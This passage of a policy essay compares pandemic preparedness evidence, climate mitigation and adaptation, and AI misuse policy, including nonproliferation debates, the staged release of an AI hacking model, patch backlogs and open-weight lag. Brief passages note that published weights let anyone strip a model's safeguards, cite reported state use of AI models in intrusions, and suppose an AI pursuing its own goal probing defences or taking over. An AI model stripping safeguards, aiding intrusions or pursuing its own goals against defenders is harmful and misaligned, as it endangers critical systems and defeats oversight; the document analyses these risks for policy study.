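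More recent plans combine these layers. In 2025 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who directs biosecurity grants at a large philanthropic funder, proposed one based on stockpiled respirators, cleaner indoor air, early detection and faster medical countermeasures. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade et al., 2026) covers prevention, detection, response and supply chains, and adds attribution, the ability to trace an attack to whoever was responsible. Attribution may deter people or states that fear punishment, but it does not prevent natural outbreaks.

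### Did preparedness scores predict what happened?

In October 2019, a few months before the COVID-19 pandemic, the Global Health Security (GHS) Index ranked 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States ranked first, but it went on to have one of the worst outcomes among rich countries.

How well the scores matched death rates depended on when they were compared, and early comparisons made them seem useless. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, compared the scores with deaths per million people up to July 2020. The correlation was 0.31 (zero means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), so countries with higher scores tended, if anything, to have more deaths. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, looked at the major countries of the European Union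 and the United Kingdom and also found a positive correlation early on, of 0.52. It had vanished by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths.

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) provides the most thorough negative result. The study covered 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021, and looked separately at how many people caught the virus and what share of those infected died. It adjusted both figures for conditions that governments cannot easily change, such as age, altitude, season and national income, then tested both for links with 28 other measures, including the GHS Index, hospital beds, corruption and trust.

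Neither the GHS Index nor a similar evaluation run by the World Health Organization (WHO) had a meaningful association with infections or with the death rate among the infected. Measures of health-care capacity had no meaningful association with them either. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic all ranked low on preparedness but had low adjusted rates of infection and of death among the infected. About 61 per cent of the variation in infections between countries remained unexplained.

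Trust, however, was associated with fewer infections. Bollyky and colleagues calculated that if every country had had at least as much trust in government as Denmark, there might have been 12.9 per cent fewer infections worldwide. For trust in other people, the figure was 40.3 per cent (uncertainty interval 24.3 to 51.4). More trusting countries also vaccinated more of their people, at least among the middle- and high-income countries where vaccines were easier to get. Trust had no clear link with the death rate among the infected.

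These percentages hold only if trust caused the difference, which the study could not establish. Low trust between people is correlated with inequality and corruption, so its apparent effect may partly reflect other features of a society. In defence of the preparedness scores, their designers meant them to show governments where the gaps were, and Bollyky and colleagues accept that capacities which made no visible difference to COVID-19 might matter against another disease.

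Critics of the early studies raised two further problems. Well-prepared countries tend to be rich and have older populations, and COVID-19 was far more dangerous to the old. Well-prepared countries also record their deaths more completely, which makes them look worse than unprepared countries that miss most of theirs. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) found that preparedness went with more complete records.

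To correct for both, Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, used excess deaths (deaths above the number expected without the pandemic). For each of 183 countries, they divided excess deaths by the number the country would have had if COVID-19 had killed people of each age at the same rate as in the United States. The correlation with the GHS score was 0.11 before this age adjustment and −0.39 after it, so better-prepared countries tended to have fewer excess deaths once age was taken into account. The link remained after adjusting for income.

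That reversal depended on one set of modelled estimates of excess deaths, and disappeared when the researchers used estimates from the WHO or *The Economist* instead. According to the GHS Index, some of the researchers also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps to produce the index. Age and under-reporting can't fully explain the negative result, because Bollyky and colleagues had already tried to correct for both. The two studies measured different outcomes and adjusted for different factors, and neither is conclusive.

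*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) offers a plausible explanation for some of the confusion. Across 59 countries, higher GHS scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the link mostly disappeared when the researchers looked at advanced and emerging economies separately. The index had largely been separating richer countries with stronger institutions from poorer ones. Of its six parts, only early detection and the "risk environment", which covers factors such as political stability and infrastructure, were significantly linked to lower mortality in 2021. The sample leaves out most poor countries because few had complete monthly death records.

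How governments used their capacity may have mattered more. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (Boyd, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compared 193 jurisdictions over 2020 and 2021. Five of them (Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan) had explicitly tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it. Their age-adjusted excess mortality averaged −2.1 per 100,000 people, slightly fewer deaths than normal, compared with 166.5 elsewhere. The study found no consistent link between strict border controls and economic growth. But four of the five are islands, and longer border closures were associated with lower mortality only on islands. The data also stop before China abandoned its policy in late 2022.

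The evidence for preparedness, at least as measured by an index, is weaker than its advocates might hope. The case for acting early is stronger, but it depends on geography and on governments that can carry out a decision.

### What carries over to AI

The mirror-life scientists gave up a goal that had no users and few foreseeable benefits. AI already helps people with their work, studies and research, so a general halt would mean giving up a great deal, and many companies and governments would resist it. The dispute over gain-of-function research is a closer comparison, because useful and dangerous work overlap there too. Mirror life may still offer a model for narrower limits on AI. Developers and governments could look for specific capabilities or designs that are dangerous and have little use, and rule them out before anyone has invested heavily in them.

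Computing also has defences that work without a diagnosis. An offline backup restores records no matter what destroyed them, much as a respirator filters out a virus that nobody has identified. Repair may even be easier with software. Someone still has to install a fix, but it can be copied almost for free, whereas a vaccine has to be manufactured dose by dose.

A pathogen can evolve resistance to a drug, but it cannot read a preparedness plan and choose the hospital with the fewest respirators. A human attacker could do this, and so might an AI system pursuing its own goal. To find out whether its AI defences work, a government would therefore have to let skilled people try to defeat them.

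Experience with the GHS Index is another reason for such tests. A country could score well on AI resilience by having an incident-response office, a reporting system and a written plan, and still respond badly. For example, if people had to stop using an AI service they relied on in an emergency, the response would depend on whether they trusted the officials asking them to stop. The evidence on trust from COVID-19 is only correlational, but it suggests that governments should build this trust before an emergency.

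## What does climate policy show about early action and adaptation?

For decades, governments have divided their response to climate change between mitigation and adaptation. Mitigation prevents some warming by emitting less greenhouse gas or absorbing more of it. Adaptation reduces the harm from the warming that still happens, through measures such as sea walls, storm warnings and drought-resistant crops.

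The subtitle of *Confronting Climate Change* (2007), a report by the international Scientific Expert Group on Climate Change and Sustainable Development, describes early action and adaptation as "avoiding the unmanageable and managing the unavoidable". The report warned that significant harm was already occurring and more was certain, so the task was to keep it from becoming a catastrophe. This approach suits a danger that varies in severity. A town can build a wall against half a metre of sea-level rise but perhaps not against three metres, so cutting emissions keeps the problem within the range that adaptation can handle.

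### Carbon lock-in

Much of the warming is now unavoidable because industrial economies built themselves around fossil fuels before anyone understood the harm. In 2000 the management scholar Gregory Unruh named this condition carbon lock-in. It resembles Arthur's model of competing technologies, with laws, habits and political interests adding to the feedback. For example, governments build roads, more people buy cars, and fuel taxes pay for more roads. Towns then spread out until residents need a car, and voters and carmakers resist change.

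Existing equipment also commits its owners to future emissions, since a coal power station can run for 40 years or more. Dan Tong and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the world's existing power stations, factories, vehicles and buildings would emit about 658 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if people used them as they had in the past. That was more than the world could then emit while keeping an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Owners can close a power station early, but they lose money by doing so.

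### When a temporary subsidy is enough

A government might still break such a lock-in with a temporary policy. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012) worked out the conditions for this in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*. In their model, an economy makes its goods from a clean input and a dirty input, roughly non-fossil and fossil energy. In each period, every scientist chooses whether to try to improve the machines used in the clean sector or the dirty one. A scientist who succeeds gets a temporary patent, and later research builds on the improved machine.

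Scientists choose the sector with the higher expected profit. If research is equally likely to succeed in both, and machines account for a third of national income, as the paper assumes, the profit from clean research relative to dirty research is approximately:

(clean price ÷ dirty price)^1.5 × (clean workers ÷ dirty workers) × (clean productivity ÷ dirty productivity)

The price term favours the backward sector because its product is scarcer and more expensive, while the productivity term favours the advanced sector because each discovery there improves an already better machine. A sector with more workers uses more machines, so inventions for it have a larger market.

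The balance between these forces depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace one input with the other. An elasticity of 3 means that if the clean input becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to the dirty one, the ratio of clean to dirty input rises by about 3 per cent.

Suppose the elasticity is 3 and clean machines are half as productive as dirty ones. The higher price of the clean input doubles the profit from clean research, but the lower productivity halves it. These effects cancel, so the difference in profit depends on market size. The clean sector has only about 40 workers for every 100 in the dirty sector, so clean research is about 40 per cent as profitable. Scientists therefore work on dirty machines, which puts the dirty sector further ahead and gives the next scientists even more reason to do the same. Without intervention, dirty production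 grows until it destroys the environment.

A subsidy of a little over one and a half times the profit from clean research would move scientists from dirty to clean research. Clean productivity would then grow by 2 per cent a year, the rate in the paper's numerical example, while dirty productivity would not grow. The clean sector would catch up in about 35 years, and from then on scientists would choose it without a subsidy. If the government waited ten years to start, dirty machines would improve by another 22 per cent in the meantime, and the subsidy would have to last about 45 years.

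Redirecting research may still not be enough, because better clean machines make the whole economy richer, and some of the extra wealth goes into producing more of the dirty input. A temporary subsidy can stop the growth of dirty production only if the elasticity is at least 1/(1 − α), where α is the share of income spent on machines. With α at one third, the threshold is 1.5.

| Elasticity | Dirty production once all research is clean | What prevents a disaster |
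|---|---|---|
| 3 | Falls by about 2% a year | A temporary subsidy |
| 1.5 | Levels off | A temporary subsidy |
| 1.2 | Grows by about 0.4% a year | Permanent intervention |
| Below 1 | Research cannot stay in the clean sector alone | An end to long-run growth |

Even above the threshold, the environment must be in good enough condition when the subsidy starts. Acemoglu and colleagues also recommend a carbon tax to reduce emissions while the clean sector catches up. Relying on the tax alone would be wasteful. In one of their simulations, it would have to start 40 times higher than with the subsidy.

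### How much does delay cost?

Acemoglu and colleagues express the loss from delaying action, compared with acting immediately, as an equivalent cut in consumption in every period. They calculate it for two elasticities and two discount rates, which set how much less people's well-being counts the further in the future it lies.

| Delay | Elasticity 10, discount rate 0.1% | Elasticity 10, discount rate 1.5% | Elasticity 3, discount rate 0.1% | Elasticity 3, discount rate 1.5% |
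|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 8.50% | 0.69% | 2.30% | 0.04% |
| 20 years | 13.37% | 0.73% | 3.88% | 0.10% |
| 30 years | 16.49% | 0.79% | 5.52% | 0.20% |

Waiting ten years can cost 8.5 per cent of consumption or almost nothing. The paper presents delay as costly, but the cost depends heavily on how much people care about the distant future. With an elasticity of 3 and the higher discount rate, the best policy does not switch research to the clean sector until about year 50. Its carbon tax rises for more than 185 years, so a policy described as "temporary" can last a very long time.

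The real elasticity is uncertain, with published estimates ranging from about 0.5 to 3, whereas the simulations use 3 and 10. Papageorgiou, Saam and Schulte (2017), in *Substitution between Clean and Dirty Energy Inputs*, used data from 26 countries and found that it was significantly above 1. This is evidence against the most pessimistic row of the earlier table, but it does not establish that the elasticity exceeds 1.5. Stronger evidence supports the claim that research follows the established technology. *Substitution between Clean and Dirty Energy with Biased Technical Change* found that technical change at French manufacturing firms had largely favoured dirty energy, despite a recent shift towards clean technologies.

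The elasticity can also change. Solar and wind power depend on the weather, so they replace coal more easily when people can store electricity. Gentile (2023) built this into a similar model in *Relying on Intermittency* and found that markets provide too little storage without government policy. A government that pays for better storage may therefore make clean energy cheaper and also raise the elasticity enough for a temporary subsidy to work.

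### How much did subsidies do for solar power?

In today's money, solar panels cost roughly $100 per watt or a little less in the mid-1970s, and well under 50 cents by 2020. Early buyers used them on satellites and in remote places without a grid. Japan began subsidising rooftop panels on a large scale in the 1990s, and from 2000 Germany guaranteed owners an above-market price for their electricity for 20 years. Chinese manufacturers then built enormous factories to meet the demand. Over the decades, the price fell by around 20 per cent each time the world's cumulative production doubled.

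This pattern does not show how much of the fall in prices the subsidies caused. Higher production lowers prices, but lower prices also increase production because cheaper panels sell better. Panel makers also benefited from the electronics industry's work on silicon.

In 2018, Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik tried to separate the causes of the fall in solar panel costs between 1980 and 2012. They calculated how much changes in factors such as panel efficiency, the amount of silicon used and factory size each contributed. They attributed roughly 60 per cent of the fall to policies that enlarged the market, because the added sales funded private research and bigger factories. That estimate depends on judgements about how much the market would have grown without the policies, but it makes a large effect plausible.

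The policies required heavy spending. At the peak, German electricity consumers were paying more than €20 billion a year to support renewable power of all kinds. The resulting cost reductions have lasted, and developers in many sunny places now build solar farms without subsidies. But climate change is still a danger. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reached a record in 2025, because demand for energy had grown and older fossil-fuel equipment was still running.

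### Removing a danger by treaty

The 1987 Montreal Protocol came much closer to removing the danger it addressed. It restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Industry already relied on CFCs when chemists discovered the problem, so the protocol came late for an example of early steering.

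The treaty succeeded anyway, partly because few companies made CFCs. The American firm DuPont alone produced about a quarter of the world's supply. Manufacturers could also develop affordable substitutes, so consumers didn't have to give up their refrigerators. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join, and from 1991 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified it.

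The original agreement would only have halved the consumption of CFCs in rich countries by the end of the 1990s. Governments tightened it in 1990 and again in 1992, when they brought forward the phase-out in rich countries to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010. Some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those too.

Enforcement still matters. After 2012, monitoring stations detected a roughly 25 per cent rise in emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned chemicals, and scientists traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery became public and the authorities acted. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition around 2040 over most of the world, and around 2066 over Antarctica.

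In a 2009 simulation, Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have disappeared by 2065 if CFC production had kept growing. So prevention can be very successful even when it isn't early or small, if there are few producers to control, good substitutes and continuing enforcement.

### What adaptation has achieved

Some of the best evidence for adaptation comes from Bangladesh. A cyclone killed at least 300,000 people there in 1970, and another killed about 140,000 in 1991. Cyclone Sidr killed around 4,000 in 2007. By then the country had built shelters and embankments and organised volunteers to spread warnings, and it evacuated many people before the storm arrived. Some of the difference was luck, because Sidr came ashore partly through mangrove forest, which absorbed some of the surge.

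Deaths from heat show a similar pattern. About 15,000 more people than usual died in France during the heatwave of August 2003, after which the government introduced a warning system and a national heat plan. Another heatwave in 2006 brought about 2,000 extra deaths, compared with the roughly 6,400 that researchers calculated from the earlier relationship between temperature and deaths. In the United States, the effect of a very hot day on mortality fell by about 75 per cent over the twentieth century. Alan Barreca and colleagues attributed nearly all of this decline to home air conditioning.

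These measures reduce deaths more easily than other losses, since people can escape a flooded town but must leave their houses behind. Adaptation can also add to the original problem, as when air conditioners run on electricity from coal. It has limits too, because coral reefs cannot move to cooler water quickly enough and some low-lying islands cannot be saved by any affordable wall. Europe had two decades of heat plans behind it by the summer of 2022, yet researchers attributed more than 60,000 deaths there to that summer's heat.

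How much weight to put on the limits of adaptation is disputed. Pielke (2026), in *The Economics of Climate Adaptation Optimism*, complains that climate advocates have long disparaged adaptation as an avoidable cost, as largely ineffective and as an obstacle to cutting emissions. Pielke and several colleagues still regard mitigation as crucial in the long term, but argue that such accounts "often invert reality". The record on deaths supports their confidence in adaptation, but it mostly concerns familiar hazards, such as cyclones, that people had many chances to learn from.

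Governments can also endorse adaptation for years without paying for much of it. The United Nations Environment Programme estimates that developing countries will need about $305 billion a year by 2035, according to Global Issues' *‘The world is not ready’* (2026). Developed countries provided between $28.2 billion and $31.7 billion in 2024, allAfrica (2026) reports, and international public finance had grown by only $1 billion since 2023. Governments aim to triple it by 2035, but even that would cover at most 29 per cent of the need. Funding between developing countries rose from $3.8 billion in 2019 to $9.6 billion in 2024, according to Xinhua's *UNEP urges increase in adaptation financing as climate risks intensify* (2026). These figures leave out what countries spend on their own adaptation, so they overstate how unprotected people are.

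### Does adaptation weaken support for prevention?

Some researchers have worried that people who learn about adaptation will see less need to cut emissions. This would be an example of what psychologists call risk compensation, where people who feel protected take more risks. The opposite effect is also possible, because discussing flood defences may remind people that floods are coming.

Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015), in *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, gave people different versions of a news article that presented an irrigation technology as a way to improve efficiency, reduce emissions or cope with drought. Political moderates who read the drought version gave climate change a higher priority and were more supportive of subsidising the technology. A second experiment did not reproduce this result, but neither experiment found that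 discussing adaptation reduced support for mitigation.

Greenhill, Dolšak and Prakash (2018), in *Exploring the Adaptation-mitigation Relationship*, asked 2,000 Americans about a proposed petrol tax. Information about the costs of adaptation made them slightly more willing to support the tax, and more specific information had a larger effect. This is limited evidence against risk compensation, because the costs of adaptation are a reason to want less adaptation. An article about cheap and effective adaptation might have had a different effect.

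A Norwegian experiment avoided that problem by describing the benefits. Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti (2025), in *Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture*, randomly assigned 513 farmers to three groups. One group watched a short video presenting cover crops, which protect the soil, as a way to make a farm more resilient. Another watched a video presenting them as a way to cut emissions, and the third watched nothing. Afterwards, 75 per cent of those who saw the adaptation video supported a national agreement to cut agricultural emissions, compared with 66 per cent of those who saw the mitigation video and 54 per cent of those who saw neither.

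The difference between the two videos was not statistically significant, so watching any video about climate change may account for part of the effect. The videos also did not change what the farmers did. About half said they intended to apply for a cover-crop subsidy that year, but only about 16 per cent applied, with almost no difference between the groups.

People may behave differently when they have to choose between mitigation and adaptation. In *Balancing Climate Change Mitigation and National Adaptation*, Heckenhahn, Feldhaus and Löschel (2024) gave 2,182 people in Germany €10 each to divide between real mitigation and adaptation in their own country. A stronger sense of near-term risks to Germany led people to give more to adaptation, and a stronger sense of long-term global risks led them to give more to mitigation. The first effect came mainly from older participants and the second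 from younger ones.

These results are compatible. People can support both policies when they don't have to fund one at the expense of the other, as respondents across nine countries did in *Public support for climate mitigation and adaptation policies across Europe*. When the budget is fixed, a vivid local danger can still lead people to shift money away from prevention. The experiments tested members of the public, so they don't show whether a company or government that would benefit from avoiding restrictions would use adaptation as an excuse.

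### Applying this to AI

AI research also builds on its own past successes, and money and engineers tend to follow the leading approach. An early subsidy or rule that favoured a safer kind of AI system could therefore have lasting effects. As with clean energy, the effects would last only if the safer system were a close substitute that did nearly everything customers wanted. If it were noticeably worse, developers would keep returning to the more dangerous design, and governments would have to keep the subsidy or rule in place indefinitely.

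Misuse is harder to address by offering a substitute. A household doesn't care which gas cools its refrigerator, but a person planning an attack wants the dangerous capability itself, so a safer model won't satisfy them, however useful others find it.

A treaty like the Montreal Protocol is more plausible for the most advanced AI models because few companies build them. Older capabilities would be difficult to police in the same way, because a copy of an open-weight model on a private computer gives off nothing comparable to the CFC-11 that distant monitoring stations can detect in the atmosphere.

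Climate change and AI risk differ even more in timing. A year of carbon dioxide emissions adds roughly 0.02°C to global temperatures, so a late start makes climate change gradually worse, although some consequences, such as the loss of an ice sheet, may be irreversible. Bangladesh had 37 years between the cyclones of 1970 and 2007 to build shelters and train volunteers. The Singapore document estimates that open-weight models catch up with a new AI capability within a year, so a hospital facing a new kind of AI-aided attack may have less than a year to prepare. Most of its defences would have to be in place before anyone had demonstrated the capability.

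## Can AI-aided hacking and biological attacks be prevented, or must society be ready for them?

A hospital would have longer to prepare for an AI-aided attack if governments could keep the necessary capability away from attackers. People who study AI misuse disagree about how long that is possible and what the downsides would be. The disagreement matters most for hacking and biological weapons, because AI might let a small group do damage that once required a state.

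### The case for nonproliferation

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a detailed case for restriction. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded a company that supplies training data. They argue that states can deter each other with threats but terrorists are less predictable, so governments have to limit what terrorists can do, as they already do by guarding enriched uranium.

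The proposal assumes that attackers have the advantage. In biology, developing a cure takes longer than releasing a pathogen, and the pathogen multiplies in the meantime. In hacking, an attacker has to find only one flaw that the defenders missed, and power grids and water systems are slow to fix flaws, a problem known as "patch lag". A browser such as Chrome gets frequent updates, but a power station may run the same flawed software for years or decades. Its operators may be unable to shut it down to update it, the software's maker may have gone out of business, or other equipment may need the old version.

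One of the three barriers Hendrycks and colleagues recommend is compute security, which means knowing where the advanced AI chips are. Sellers would need a licence that names the buyer, owners would report resales, and inspectors would check that the chips had not moved. A chip can also determine which country it is in by timing signals from several landmarks, and its built-in code could switch it off if it had crossed a border without permission.

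Information security is meant to keep terrorists from stealing a model's weights and employees from leaking them on principle. Hendrycks and colleagues think trying to keep out the best state spies would be self-defeating, partly because American companies would lose many of their Chinese researchers. They suspect that publishing a dangerous model's weights would be far worse than losing them to a rival state, because publication is irreversible and gives terrorists access too. They suggest an international agreement not to release the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

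The remaining barrier is the safeguards in models that the public can use. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and interrupt it when its internal activity indicates that it is working on weapons. A virologist with a legitimate need could get fuller access after an identity check. Governments would test the safeguards, and the law would presume a developer partly liable if its model helped cause a disaster.

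No barrier has to be perfect. If each of the three independently stopped 80 per cent of attackers, only 0.8 per cent would get past them all. But the barriers are not independent. Publishing a model's weights defeats both information security and the safeguards, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. Compute security would do little to stop people from using the published model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

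### Toner's reply

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, answered the proposal in 2025. Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, breaks the usual argument into five steps:

1. AI is becoming increasingly advanced, including at coding and scientific research.
2. At some point this could make it much easier for malicious people to do enormous harm.
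3. There are enough such people that some will try.
4. Society can't yet reliably stop them, and a single attack could be catastrophic.
5. The only way to manage the risk is to prevent widespread access to these models.

Toner accepts the first four, and there is already some evidence for the third. *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's model Claude in September 2025 to try to break into companies and government agencies. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) mentions an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents. Neither case shows that terrorists can do the same, but people are clearly trying to use AI for serious attacks.

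Toner's objection to the fifth step distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target concerns the most advanced systems at any given time, while a fixed-capability target concerns a particular level of ability, such as enough skill to help a novice attack a power grid. Few organisations can afford to build frontier systems, so a government can keep track of them. But a terrorist needs only a model that is good enough, and a model of any given ability gets cheaper to reproduce every year.

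Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which building an atomic bomb takes less and less uranium. At first, governments could guard the mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large garden, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The restrictions would become more invasive as they became less effective, and Toner also considers them a threat to freedom.

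### How fast does the cost fall?

Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that AI algorithms become about six times more efficient each year, so that a developer can get the same performance from a sixth of the computation. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model that cost $100 million in computing to train. If the price of computing stays the same, the cost of reproducing it falls as follows:

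| Years after the first model | Computing cost of an equally capable model |
|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million |
| 1 | $17 million |
| 2 | $2.8 million |
| 3 | $460,000 |
| 4 | $77,000 |
| 5 | $13,000 |

If a model costs $100 million to train and the computation needed to match it falls sixfold a year, a group with $1 million could afford to train an equivalent after about two years and seven months. Had the first model cost ten times as much, the group would have to wait only another 15 months or so. To keep covering equally capable models, a licensing threshold based on computation would have to fall by a factor of 216 within three years. Even if progress slowed to threefold a year, the group would still eventually be able to afford the model, after a little over four years.

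These figures make reproduction look easier than it is, because a developer also needs data, skilled engineers and the improved algorithms, which companies often keep secret. But an attacker does not need to train a model if someone else publishes a suitable one. The cost of running the model then matters more than the cost of training it.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared the cost of hacking tasks that both models in a pair could solve every time. At advertised prices, Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model, cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28, about 45 times less. Costs in another pair differed by a factor of only 2.5, so they don't fall at a single rate.

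### Using the time before a capability spreads

Toner instead proposes making full use of the adaptation buffer. Companies can lengthen it by keeping their newest models private for some months or years. Researchers can give defenders more time to prepare by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. During the buffer, governments could help power and water operators overhaul their security, and software companies could build the best models into defensive tools. Against biological attacks, Toner suggests measures such as screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens.

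This is less opposed to nonproliferation than it sounds. Toner has found that many supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only to delay open releases by a year or two and give defenders early access. The disagreement is with Hendrycks and colleagues, who seem to want lasting restrictions.

Toner does not promise that adaptation will work. The buffer may be too short, or the changes too hard to make in time. Someone may discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer at all. Several new threats might also arrive at once.

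The argument also does not cover an AI takeover. People have long adapted to tools that criminals misuse, but they have never dealt with machines more capable than themselves. Some of the same controls may also work better on frontier AI projects. Export controls on chips cannot stop someone from running eight chips in a basement, but they can limit who builds a cluster of hundreds of thousands.

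### The release of Claude Mythos

Anthropic put something close to Toner's plan into practice in 2026. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It did not release the model to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave access to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical systems, so that they could repair their own software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security.

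In its 22 May update, Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox. Open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, were much slower and had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Some maintainers asked the company to slow its reports because they needed time to write fixes.

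On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the project was adding about 150 organisations, including suppliers of power, water and health care. The announcement predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. It said that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release.

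A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes it as a version of Mythos that passes questions about hacking and biology to a weaker model. According to Cyber Daily's *Tall tales and code*, Anthropic told users that it had set these safeguards cautiously and they would sometimes catch harmless requests, but that they took effect in under 5 per cent of sessions. The public therefore waited nine weeks for the model but did not get its full hacking ability. In October, Anthropic moved the Glasswing partners into a wider scheme with three levels of access for security professionals who qualify.

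Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws it has reported to open-source projects, which we can use to see how much defenders repaired in the meantime. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the figures for 22 May, and Anthropic gives those for 2 November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
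| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between these dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if nobody found another flaw. The gap is partly an artefact of counting, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without telling anyone, and some of the reports may be false alarms. Outside experts had checked only 6,376 of nearly 38,000 suspected flaws, though 94 per cent of the ones they checked were real.

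In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier responded to the May figures by complaining that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. His criticism of the pace of patching has held up reasonably well for open-source software. It is less fair to the companies that repaired their own code, because these counts do not include them.

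### Was the model really that good at hacking?

In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review separates finding a flaw from exploiting it, and combines about 15 benchmarks that mostly measure exploitation. On that combined scale, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

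The improvement in finding flaws was less certain. In May, the number of serious vulnerabilities published by 21 organisations was 262 per cent above its 2025 level, but those organisations had also begun spending far more on the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, one of the most heavily checked pieces of software, had already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms.

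The clearest improvement was in exploiting flaws, the skill that attackers need most. Defenders also get some benefit, because a model that can demonstrate an exploit can confirm that a flaw is real, so people waste less time on false alarms.

### How long was the buffer?

Anthropic could decide when to release its own model but couldn't control when other developers would catch up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has the latest measurement, from 16 October 2026. The best open-weight model in hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind closed models. In July, AISI found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

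Estimates of how far open models lag in general ability also vary. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, which suggests public scores may overstate open models' ability.

With a lag of six to seven months, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would have been due in October or November 2026. It may take longer, because Mythos Preview was so far ahead of the trend, and AISI warns that its figures do not predict how soon open models will match it. But by 2 November, nearly seven months after the announcement, maintainers were known to have patched only one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

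Users remain exposed until a patch reaches them. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws in Firefox after the developers published the fixes but before users received them. Defenders therefore have to both write and deliver updates faster.

Z.ai had also tried to limit access to GLM-5.3. It first gave the model only to selected security partners, according to Axios, and delayed publishing the weights while it completed safety work, Aminu Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. By mid-October its weights were nevertheless open. An American executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary 30-day review before companies deploy frontier models, but it reportedly does not cover open-source ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

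Open models also help defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used an earlier version of GLM to defend itself during a break-in. A ban on open models capable of hacking would have removed this defence as well as the danger.

### Can a developer leave the hacking out?

A developer could try to steer a model away from hacking by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data, but this would probably achieve little. Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill at programming and reasoning, which a developer would want to keep.

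If the developer then published the weights, anyone could train the model further on the missing material. Other developers may want to include such material. Axios reports that Chinese laboratories are fine-tuning their open-weight models to be better at cybersecurity tasks.

Removing data may work better in biology, where the dangerous knowledge is more specialised. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered this knowledge out of the training data for fairly small models. The models kept their other abilities and resisted extensive attempts to teach them the missing knowledge afterwards. They could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt, so the method can't replace other controls.

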